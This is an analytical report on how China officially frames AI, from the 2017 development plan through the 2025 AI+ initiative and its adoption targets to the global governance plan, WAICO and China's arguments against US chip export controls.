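# How China officially describes AI: national strategic priority and "AI+" adoption across the economy

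## The 2017 plan and AI as a national strategic priority

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a national priority in China since at least July 2017, when the central government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Chinese officials sometimes describe AI as a strategic technology that the state has to plan and support because national power depends on it. At other times they describe it as a general tool for factories, farms, hospitals and courts to adopt, much as these once adopted electricity.

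In economics, a general-purpose technology is one, like electricity, whose value comes from use in many sectors. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors to ordinary users across an economy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks, and people who speak of an AI race often mean a race to AGI. Export controls are government limits on selling goods and technology abroad, or on giving foreigners access to them. The American controls on advanced AI chips matter most for China.

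### Who speaks for the Chinese state

The Communist Party sets the direction and the government works out the details. The Politburo, some two dozen leaders under General Secretary Xi Jinping, is at the top of the Party. It holds a study session roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An expert lectures on one policy subject, Xi gives a speech, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary, known as a readout. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national plans. Under it, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) coordinates economic planning, and the ministries write programmes for their own fields.

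How binding these documents are depends partly on their type. Party and government rules in force since July 2012 list fifteen kinds of official document (CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions* reproduces the rules in Chinese). An "opinion" offers views on an important question and ways of handling it, while a "notice" passes down matters that lower bodies must carry out. "Plan" is not on the list, so the State Council issued its 2017 plan under a notice. The original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (State Council, 2017), begins with an instruction to every province and ministry to implement the plan conscientiously.

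The list also omits "initiative", which translates two Chinese words. The AI+ initiative, a programme for building AI into the whole economy, is a *xingdong*, an action within China. The State Council set it out in an opinion in August 2025. China's Global AI Governance Initiative is a *changyi*, a non-binding proposal to other governments.

Notices and opinions such as these fall outside China's Law on Legislation and so lack the force of law, according to the database Climate Change Laws of the World. But official documents outside that law still count as generally binding, according to Horsley's *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*. Officials certainly act on them. After the AI+ opinion, the NDRC and National Energy Administration issued their own, *关于推进“人工智能+”能源高质量发展的实施意见* (2025), which calls for at least five specialised AI models in deep use across power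 grids, coal, oil and gas by 2027. For lower-level officials, a State Council opinion is close to an order, though they have some freedom in how to carry it out.

The legislature has since tried to make the ranking of plans stricter with a National Development Planning Law. Zhou Guangquan, of its Constitution and Law Committee, argues that the law strictly subordinates local and sectoral plans to the national one. The research firm China Policy, in *Two Sessions*, finds the penalties for unauthorised changes too vague to be effective.

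### What the State Council planned in 2017

The State Council began the plan by describing AI as "a new focus of international competition", in the English of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It wrote that the major developed countries were using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and security. Because China's own security situation had become more complex, it argued, the country had to raise AI to "the national strategic level" and seize the initiative. It also acknowledged that China, though second in the world in scientific papers and patents on AI, lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms.

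Within two days, the science ministry was describing the plan's aims more gently. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) records that vice-minister Li Meng told reporters China did not aim to challenge the standing of other countries and that the plan responded to social and economic needs. His denial is hard to reconcile with the plan's repeated language about "first-mover advantage" and "commanding heights". He was right about the needs, because the plan follows its paragraph on competition with one on AI as a "new engine of economic development" and then one on an ageing population, the environment and public services.

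The goals come in three steps, each with output targets in yuan.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and uses world-leading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and use all world-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

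To hit these numbers, the core industry would have to grow by about a fifth every year after 2020. The State Council did not define "core" or "related", but its figures put the related industries at about seven to twelve times the size of the core. So even in 2017, the planners expected most of the money to come from outside the core AI industry.

A separate passage of the plan covers the armed forces, under the policy that English-language writers call civil-military integration or military-civil fusion. The State Council wanted regular channels for sharing technology in both directions between the arms industry and research institutes, universities and companies. It also wanted AI to support military command, simulation and equipment, and it included national defence in the goals for 2025 and 2030. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Elsa Kania, one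 of the translators, expected the Chinese military to draw on civilian advances, but warned that transferring breakthroughs would not always be straightforward. Rogier Creemers complained in the same collection that foreign observers dwelt on the military, which was one goal among others, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. The plan's layout supports his reading, since the military passage is a single paragraph and the civilian uses fill whole chapters. The layout is decent evidence of what the State Council wanted provinces and companies to do, but weak evidence of military effort, which no government lays out in full in a public document.

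The civilian chapters set specific goals by sector. For manufacturing, the State Council asked for smart factories with networked equipment and for cloud services that smaller firms could use. Farming was to get smart pastures, fisheries and orchards, and a monitoring network joining satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. In health care, the planned uses included surgical robots, diagnostic assistants and epidemic monitoring. Courts were to use AI to collect evidence, analyse cases and read legal documents. The State Council also wanted Chinese AI widely used in the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

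The chapters on general use cover video analysis, biometric identification and police products as well as convenience for citizens. The State Council also expected AI to detect shifts in "group cognition" and help maintain social stability, so the official description of AI as a "tool" does not refer only to peaceful uses. China officially described AI as both a strategic priority and a tool from the start, before the AI+ initiative.

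### Ministries, provinces and companies

Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot" because it lacked a single clear objective like that of the American Moon programme. The plan reminded Creemers of a child's letter to Santa, with little about how to achieve its goals except by spending money, and with some phrases included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers still took it seriously because leaders had spent political capital on it and would put considerable resources behind it.

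A Party-state leading group on science reform had overall charge of the 2017 plan, and the Ministry of Science and Technology housed the office that was to push it forward. Research money was to follow what the State Council called a "1 + N" formula, with one new megaproject for basic theory and shared technologies, plus an open-ended number of existing programmes on chips, robotics, brain science, quantum computing and other fields. AGI is not among the eight areas of basic theory the plan names, but under "hybrid" intelligence, where people and machines work together, the State Council hoped for systems whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

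The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then wrote a three-year action plan, dated December 2017, with targets a factory manager could check. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of it gives the goals for 2020:

- Chinese speech recognition at 96% average accuracy
- machine translation between Chinese and English at over 85%
- AI chips for cloud computing that perform 128 trillion operations a second
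- smart televisions with over 90% of their market

The last two show how broad the range was, from chips for training AI models, which are clearly strategic goods, to smart televisions, which are consumer appliances.

Local governments had their own reasons to join in, since an AI cluster brings investment. *中国智谷·重庆智能产业发展规划（2019-2023年）* (2019), a Chongqing district's plan, came from Chongqing Zhigu, a local development company, and the western branch of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute. In November 2017 the science ministry picked Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. All four already led in those fields or had large stakes in them. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, also among the translators, doubted that planners would do much of the leading,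 because private companies had the data and could pay for the talent. The State Council had partly conceded this by making "market-dominant" one of the plan's four principles and leaving the choice of technical route to companies.

The State Council's 2017 plan spread work on AI widely, so there was no single test of success as there would be for a central laboratory with one director and one goal. The national research programme could fall short while a Chongqing district filled its industrial park and televisions sold well, and the district and the television makers could still truthfully report progress. The plan also used the language of concentrated effort, praising the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings".

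### Has China already met the 2030 target?

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China's "core smart economy industries" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan, according to the official English version, Xi (2026), *Full text*. The wording is slightly stronger in the Chinese version, Xi (2026), *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, where the industries have "already exceeded" a trillion. The 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan was for the "core AI industry". Officials may have changed what they count along with the name, so the figure may not show that China met the target four years early.

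The industry ministry still uses the old name, "core AI industry", in its figures. At its annual conference, it put the industry's size above 1 trillion yuan for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025). By March 2026 the minister, Li Lecheng, was giving a figure of more than 1.2 trillion, as reported in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). CAICT gave the same total, up 40% in a year, and China Daily (2026) reports that CAICT attributed 55% of it to applications and 38% to the foundational segment, which had grown by 59%.

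Ma (2026) reports in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* that the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under the same ministry, valued the "core industries for smart economy" at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025. The term is Xi's, and the total is about four times CAICT's. Statisticians had still not settled what to count by June 2026, when *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), a conference abstract, proposed including computing services, data services, algorithmic models and smart devices. That work had reached the stage of pilot calculations at provincial level.

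So nobody can show that the 2017 target and Xi's figure count the same thing. The most likely explanation is that Xi took the ministry's trillion and gave it the newer label, because "over a trillion" would be a strange way to describe 4.77 trillion. If so, and if the ministry counts roughly what the planners had in mind, China passed its 2030 output target in 2025, the year for which the planners had asked for only 400 billion yuan. The second assumption is a large one because the State Council never wrote down a definition. Output also doesn't measure whether Chinese theory and technology lead the world, which was the main goal for 2030.

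### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

The consultancy Trivium China noted in *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) that AI is the only science and technology subject to have had two Politburo study sessions. Such sessions are partly signals to lower officials, so the wording of the readouts matters.

Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on the 2017 plan, lectured at the session of 31 October 2018. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout, Xi calls AI a "strategic technology" with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other things along behind it. Xi wanted China to win the initiative in global technological competition and to keep core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also said that China's advantages were its mass of data and the size of its market, so research should follow demand,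 and invention and industrial use should support each other. He then discussed AI in farming, industry and services, followed by schools, medicine, housing, transport and care for the elderly.

The newsletter writer Bishop (2018) concluded from the session that the Party saw AI as the main technological battleground of the future, with massive economic, social and military advantages for the winner. That reading fits what Xi said about core technologies better than it fits the long passages on public services.

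The Politburo returned to AI on 25 April 2025, under a headline that combined the two ideas, "Persist in Being Self-Reliant, Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications" (CSET's translation). AI was again described as a "strategic technology". Xi called for the state to mobilise resources nationwide and, unlike in the 2018 readout, named high-end chips and basic software as weak points. The obvious reason for the change is that the United States had imposed export controls on chips in the meantime. But Xi also asked for an innovation system "led by enterprises", with users as partners, and the policy tools included government procurement and AI education at every stage of schooling.

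State media emphasized different themes from Xi's 2025 remarks. Cao's *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (2025) uses "first-mover advantage" and "competitive edge" in its subheading, while Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi told officials to "prioritize practical application". Xi closed by saying that AI could be an "international public good" and that China should help Global South countries build up their own capabilities, a theme absent from the 2018 readout.

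## The "AI+" initiative and its targets for adoption

Four months after the Politburo session of April 2025, the State Council set numerical targets for the use of AI across the economy. The formula behind them dated from July 2015, when the State Council (2015) issued opinions on "Internet Plus", a campaign to bring the internet into manufacturing, farming, energy and public services. The State Council complained that traditional companies did not know how to use the internet and that internet companies did not understand traditional industries. The campaign had eleven parts, and USITO's *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan* lists AI last.

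The Chinese government's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016) gave AI its own programme within "Internet+". It covered smart homes, self-driving cars, drones, security systems, wearables and robots, and set a goal of creating a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan by 2018. So officials were already planning to build AI into other industries a year before the 2017 plan made it a national strategy.

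The phrase "AI Plus" appeared in the government's annual work report on 5 March 2024 (Xinhua, *China to launch AI Plus initiative*, 2024). It was in one sentence of a passage on digital industry (quoted in Center for Data Innovation, 2024). *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) dates the launch to a Party economic conference in December 2024, nine months after the work report. The 2025 work report was more specific. In it, the government promised wide use of large AI models and said it wanted to develop connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, and robots (gov.cn, *Chinese robots show skills*, 2025).

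### The Opinions of August 2025

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or the AI+ Opinions, are dated 21 August and were published on 26 August. They cover six fields of AI use.

| Field | Examples |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, AI in quantum and 6G research |
| Industry | AI in design, testing and production; farm robots; AI agents in finance, law and logistics |
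| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, wearables, companionship apps |
| Public welfare | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, care for the elderly |
| Governance | Government paperwork, public tenders, disaster warning, policing, pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source AI and help for the Global South |

Eight kinds of support follow: better models, data, computing power, a good environment for applications, open-source software, skilled people, policy and law, and security. The Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* points out that the fields cover an enormous part of the economy and society. Some goals are as loose as a "better quality of life".

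The State Council aims for the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2030, the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth. For 2035, the State Council set no percentage, only the aim of having fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". It gave no starting figure for any of these targets.

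Readers have interpreted the 70% target in at least three ways. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* reads it as a share of the population, or nearly a billion people. *China's AI blueprint* (2025), in the state magazine Beijing Review, describes it as the penetration of "AI technology" in general, and Singer applies the later 90% target to wide parts of the economy. Translations also differ, and the one in Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* includes "and other applications" after devices and agents, which would let officials count almost anything. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney finds no guidance on how to measure penetration.

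In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan argues that this vagueness matters less than it would in a law because the targets work as a signal. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls the method "call-and-response". The State Council announces a priority, and officials do whatever they can to advance it because this improves their performance reviews and chances of promotion. After the 2017 plan, one Beijing police branch spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Sheehan considers many such projects wasteful individually, but believes that the campaigns of 2015 and 2017 sped up the industries they targeted.

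### From a trial to a sale

A policy signal alone does not make an AI product work in a factory. *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (Economic Information Daily, 2025) reports that when the Opinions came out, an NDRC official cited mismatches between supply and demand and "last-mile" obstacles as reasons for issuing them. For example, a software company cannot make a model reliable in a steelworks without the steelworks' data and a place to test it, but the steelworks has little reason to let an unproven product near its furnaces.

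The State Council's remedy starts with access to test sites and data. Government departments and state-owned companies are to open "application scenarios", the official term for real sites and tasks where developers can try out their products. Publicly funded projects are to release copyrighted material where the law allows, and the State Council encourages experiments in which data owners receive compensation or a share of the revenue.

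National pilot bases then develop the prototype into a product that other companies can copy. Each base serves one industry, brings together computing power, models and data, works on problems that many companies share, and turns successful solutions into standards. China had more than 30 of these bases by December 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). At one in Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is working on industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects.

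In its call for projects, for example, the pilot base for mobile devices in Dongguan publishes each task with a test, and teams apply to take it on. A team working on AI glasses has until the end of 2026 to deliver at least 25 prototypes with at least four functions that work across different apps. For drones, the base wants developers to prefer Chinese products for the main computing and control parts. A team could pass these engineering tests without making any sales.

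Computing power is the next obstacle. The State Council wants a national network that matches users with spare capacity, including in data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheap. It also wants companies to rent computing through the cloud. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), cites CAICT's estimate that cloud use is about 28% in China, against roughly 60% in the United States. State companies and agencies have preferred to keep machines on their own premises, and the resulting small data centres compete for the same scarce chips.

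Anyone can download and adapt open-source models, so adopters do not have to pay to develop their own. The State Council wants universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects and to count such contributions when evaluating staff.

Public procurement supplies early customers. In the same forum, Charles Sun of Yale reports that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when agencies evaluate bids. He adds that subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors.

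The last element is tolerance of failure, which the Opinions cover in only one clause. The State Council asked for better rules on "trial-and-error and fault tolerance", which in Chinese administration protect officials whose honest experiments go wrong. These rules matter because a manager who risks blame for a failed trial, and gets little credit for a successful one, will probably not buy AI.

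### Chips, clusters and national security

In the Opinions, the State Council also called for things that most adopters of AI will never buy. These include "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, breakthroughs in AI chips and their software, and research into basic theory and new model architectures. They also include, in the chapter on governance, the use of AI in public-security early warning, in the control of online information and in "maintaining and shaping national security".

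Adoption also serves these strategic aims. When a pilot base prefers Chinese processors, or an agency gives domestic products a discount, the hospitals and factories that adopt AI become customers for the chip industry that the state wants to build. This probably makes adoption slower or more expensive wherever foreign chips are better, a drawback that the Opinions do not mention.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030 that the legislature adopted in March 2026, brings the two aims even closer together. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. In EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government intends to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", which describes adoption in terms of competition. The plan repeats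 the six fields of the AI+ initiative and calls for advanced chip manufacturing, high-performance processors and high-density memory. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), it also promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other frontier technologies. The defence publisher Janes notes its emphasis on AI and autonomous systems for the armed forces.

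The State Council's Opinions call for faster work on very large clusters. The plan is more cautious and provides for feasibility studies before construction.

None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI penetration. The closest is the share of GDP from the core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. That target is "anticipatory", whereas the targets for grain, clean air and carbon emissions are binding. An official who misses the State Council's target for AI devices therefore does not miss any of the plan's headline targets.

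### Plans for single industries

Ministries have written the more practical instructions. The first was the NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), released that September. CSET notes in its introduction that the document covers the use of AI in energy but not how to find enough electricity for AI.

The industry ministry, MIIT, issued the plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), with seven other bodies. These include the internet regulator, the education ministry and the agency that supervises large state-owned companies. Xinhua also mentions plans for transport and recycling. In education, the Five-Year Plan calls for "intelligent learning companions" and AI-assisted teachers. The State Council proposes that software companies move from selling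 programs to renting out models and agents as services.

### What does 80% penetration mean?

Xinhua reported on 1 December 2026 that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries was above 80%, according to NDRC data. The article does not explain which industries are "key" or how much AI a company must use to be counted.

The penetration rate depends heavily on how it is defined. In a hypothetical group of 100 equal-sized companies, 80 use AI somewhere, perhaps in a camera that checks for scratches or a chatbot that answers customers, and AI does 5% of the work in those 80. Penetration is 80% if one counts companies, but 4% if one counts work across all 100. If the 80 companies triple their use of AI, the first figure stays at 80% and the second rises to 12%. A rate that counts companies therefore misses most of the change that the AI+ initiative is supposed to bring about.

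The NDRC's 80% figure and China's 2027 target of 70% measure different things, so the figure doesn't show that China has beaten its target a year early. The target is for new-generation devices and agents, while the 80% is for AI of any kind, which may include inspection systems much older than the initiative. The 80% also applies only to key industries, and the State Council never named the group to which the 70% applies. If 80 of 100 hypothetical companies used some form of AI but only 30 used agents, the 80% would be correct, but the penetration rate for agents would be 30%.

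Officials have partly answered the complaint about vague measures. China Electronics News reports that in 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies launched national standards that set grades and test methods for how "intelligent" an AI device is. Statisticians could use them to count devices above a certain grade. But the standards do not cover agents or settle whether to count people, households or companies.

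There is little independent evidence on how deeply companies use AI. Sheehan cites the newsletter ChinAI, which called the rush by state companies and local governments to adopt the Chinese model DeepSeek in 2025 "shallow, narrow, and slow". The market research company IDC found that over 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun to use generative AI, which produces text and images, in core processes such as research and customer service. More than 30% reported costs they could not control. IDC was arguing that companies need budgets for AI, and leading companies are not typical. Still, if only about 60% of leading companies had begun using generative AI in core processes, the NDRC's 80% probably includes older kinds of AI or much lighter use.

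Government surveyors have started asking companies directly about AI. Wei (2026), in the National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper, reports on a survey of 200 manufacturers in Hefei, a city with a large AI cluster, and considers the benefits of AI there substantial. A similar survey in cities without such a cluster would be a better test of AI's benefits.

### Money, duplication and weak demand

The call-and-response method encourages copying. Schaefer describes local governments that built data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether there was enough power or demand. The NDRC acknowledged the danger within days of the Opinions' publication. NDRC official Zhang Kailin told reporters that China would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" (Fortune, 2025), and Xi had given a similar warning a month before. The Five-Year Plan now calls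 for "orderly" construction under national coordination. It is doubtful that this will work while local officials earn promotion by responding to the same signal, though the central government can at least refuse to approve a data centre.

Singer predicted in September 2025 that the initiative would fall short mainly for lack of money. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had dropped to 4.7 billion dollars in the second quarter, the lowest in a decade, and local governments were in debt. Sheehan's figures show a similar decline in AI investment, from about 25 billion dollars in 2021 to 8.6 billion in 2024. He also gives the opposing case, that the richest cities still have money and could prove the value of AI before private companies spread it further.

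The State Council responded by promising more public funding and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return. Some of the money has come. Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, reports that bank loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that several Chinese chip and AI companies had sold shares to the public. This weakens Singer's argument about finance.

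His other argument has held up better. He writes that payment apps and food delivery already worked when China spread them in the 2010s, whereas a hospital needs months or years to fit AI into its routines. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, largely agrees. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang says the main obstacles in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, more than the limits of the models. The NDRC's answer is the pilot bases, which are meant to solve such problems once for a whole industry. It also points to more than 10,000 advanced smart factories that already use AI for inspection, monitoring and fault diagnosis.

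Weak demand is harder to fix with a pilot base. The Five-Year Plan acknowledges that "effective demand is sluggish" and that the gap between strong supply and weak demand is "acute". The planners hope that new products will create demand, so the plan's AI+ measures for consumption include AI phones, robots and "AI experience centers". But households that worry about their jobs tend to put off buying a new phone, and AI may add to that worry. Sheehan notes that drivers in Wuhan have protested against the technology company Baidu's robotaxis. In the Opinions, the State Council promised training, assessments of the risk to employment, and support for uses of AI that create jobs. Yang expects AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure, which raises output whether or not the infrastructure is used well.

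## The 2025 global plan and China's objection to export controls

The Global AI Governance Action Plan (the global plan) covers global cooperation, the sixth field of the AI+ initiative. The World AI Conference in Shanghai adopted it on 26 July 2025, a month before the State Council published the AI+ Opinions. On 23 July, the Trump administration had released its AI Action Plan, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described as a blueprint for exporting far more American AI to allies and staying ahead of China. China also offered to supply other countries with AI that week, and complained at the same time about American limits on technology, especially chips.

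### The global plan and Li Qiang's speech

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists define a public good as something, such as a lighthouse, that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. An AI model that anyone may download comes close to this definition, but a data centre does not, because its owner can turn customers away and two customers cannot both have full use of one chip. Chinese officials use the phrase more loosely, to mean something all countries should share in. They are also inconsistent about whether AI is already such a good. Premier Li Qiang, who opened the conference, said only that it should become one, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

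Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI, and one borrows the domestic slogan "AI Plus". The plan calls for faster construction of clean power, networks and data centres around the world, with common standards for computing power. It also calls for helping the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Under another point, the leading AI countries should build infrastructure and compile datasets with developing ones, set up joint laboratories and run training courses.

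The 2025 global plan encourages cross-border open-source communities that share technical documentation and other resources, to lower costs for newcomers and keep countries from paying for the same work twice. But it calls for the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology and does not specify who decides what is sensitive, so a government could justify many export controls by classifying the technology as sensitive.

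The plan calls for the United Nations to be "the main channel" for closing the digital gap between rich and poor countries. It also supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Working through the UN suits China because most UN members are developing countries.

The plan is not binding. It uses verbs such as "encourage" and "support" and names no sums of money. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, still sees a change of philosophy in it, writing in *A new paradigm* (2025) that the plan treats AI as a "strategic resource for global development" and respects a right to development. Here "strategic" refers to the needs of poorer countries, whereas in domestic policy it refers to national power.

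Li's speech was sharper than the plan. He did not name the United States, but he warned that with "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" AI would become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, as quoted in Parwaz Radio's *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens*. He also mentioned a shortage of AI chips, according to Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025). CTILS's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* reports that Li said China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with the Global South, and that AI must remain a tool under human control. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he considered global AI governance fragmented and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

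### From proposal to organisation, July 2026

Within a year, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among the founders. Under the agreement, WAICO is to uphold the UN Charter and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

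WAICO, a new body in Shanghai, is slightly at odds with a plan that made the UN the main channel. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Outside analysts mostly see WAICO as a rival to American-led groups. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, that it was China's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. In a later DigiChina forum, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not done particularly well. Schaefer thinks this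 offer is more attractive than most, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules that others wrote, but wants to see a broader range of members before believing in it.

Xi himself gave the main speech on 17 July. In Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, he said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and made three offers to developing countries:

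- 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years
- centres for AI applications, developed with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League
- a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, for 30 countries

The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year, or ten per country if 100 countries share them equally. That might be enough to train the officials who write a country's AI policy, but not enough to staff an industry.

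On the same day, the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including data, access to computing power, open source and training specialists. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) adds that the NDRC also published ten case studies of Chinese AI projects with other countries.

In his speech, Xi also said he wanted AI "always under human control" and called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in the DigiChina forum that this was the first time Xi was known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk of AI in particular, though in January he had raised it as a risk of future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that he necessarily meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term, which is roughly that a system might pursue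 aims its makers never intended. An essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech suggests a broader worry about preserving human judgement and power.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the same forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Lu thinks the leaders took the dangers of the models themselves less seriously when Chinese models lagged behind.

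### The argument against chip controls

Xi also asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Chinese officials had been making this complaint since the United States first imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. The argument behind it is spread across speeches and press briefings, but it comes to something like this:

1. AI is a good that all countries should share.
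2. Every country therefore has an equal right to develop and use it.
3. American controls block that right by stretching "national security" to cover ordinary trade.
4. The controls are therefore unjust.

In his 2026 speech, Xi came closest to giving a reason for the claim that AI is a shared good. He said that AI "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and recalled that scientists from around the world had worked on it for 70 years. This is a decent reason to share research, and perhaps models trained on what people everywhere have written, but a much weaker reason to share chips, which particular companies make at great expense and can sell only once.

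The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023, states that all countries, whatever their size or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", and that China opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) applied this idea in September 2025, after the United States added Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The ministry accused the United States of "placing its own interests above the development rights of other countries".

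Such a right could mean that no country may interfere with another's work on AI, or that countries with the best technology have to sell it. If the United States declines to sell its own chips, it violates only the second, much more demanding version. But American controls have gone further from the start. Reuters (2022) reported that the October 2022 rules could cut China off from certain chips made anywhere in the world with American equipment. China's case is stronger against rules like this because they affect its trade with third countries that may want to sell.

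### The American grounds and the Chinese replies

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), American officials said they introduced the first controls because China used advanced chips for weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, also said that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". That is the goal of the 2017 plan, so she was citing China's own strategy as a reason for the controls.

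The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) that the bureau also tied the rules to a remark by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

Chinese spokespeople focused on this second aim. The day after the controls appeared, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said they were meant to preserve American "technological hegemony". A week later, she accused the United States of overstretching "the national security concept" and abusing export controls to hobble Chinese companies (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*). When Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, the commerce ministry made much the same accusations and added "unilateral bullying", according to Business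 Today's *China accuses US of abusing export control on semiconductors* (2023).

The United States has also eased some controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, provided that buyers and sellers met certain security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). This makes it harder for the United States to describe the chips as a grave military danger and for China to describe the controls as a steady campaign of suppression.

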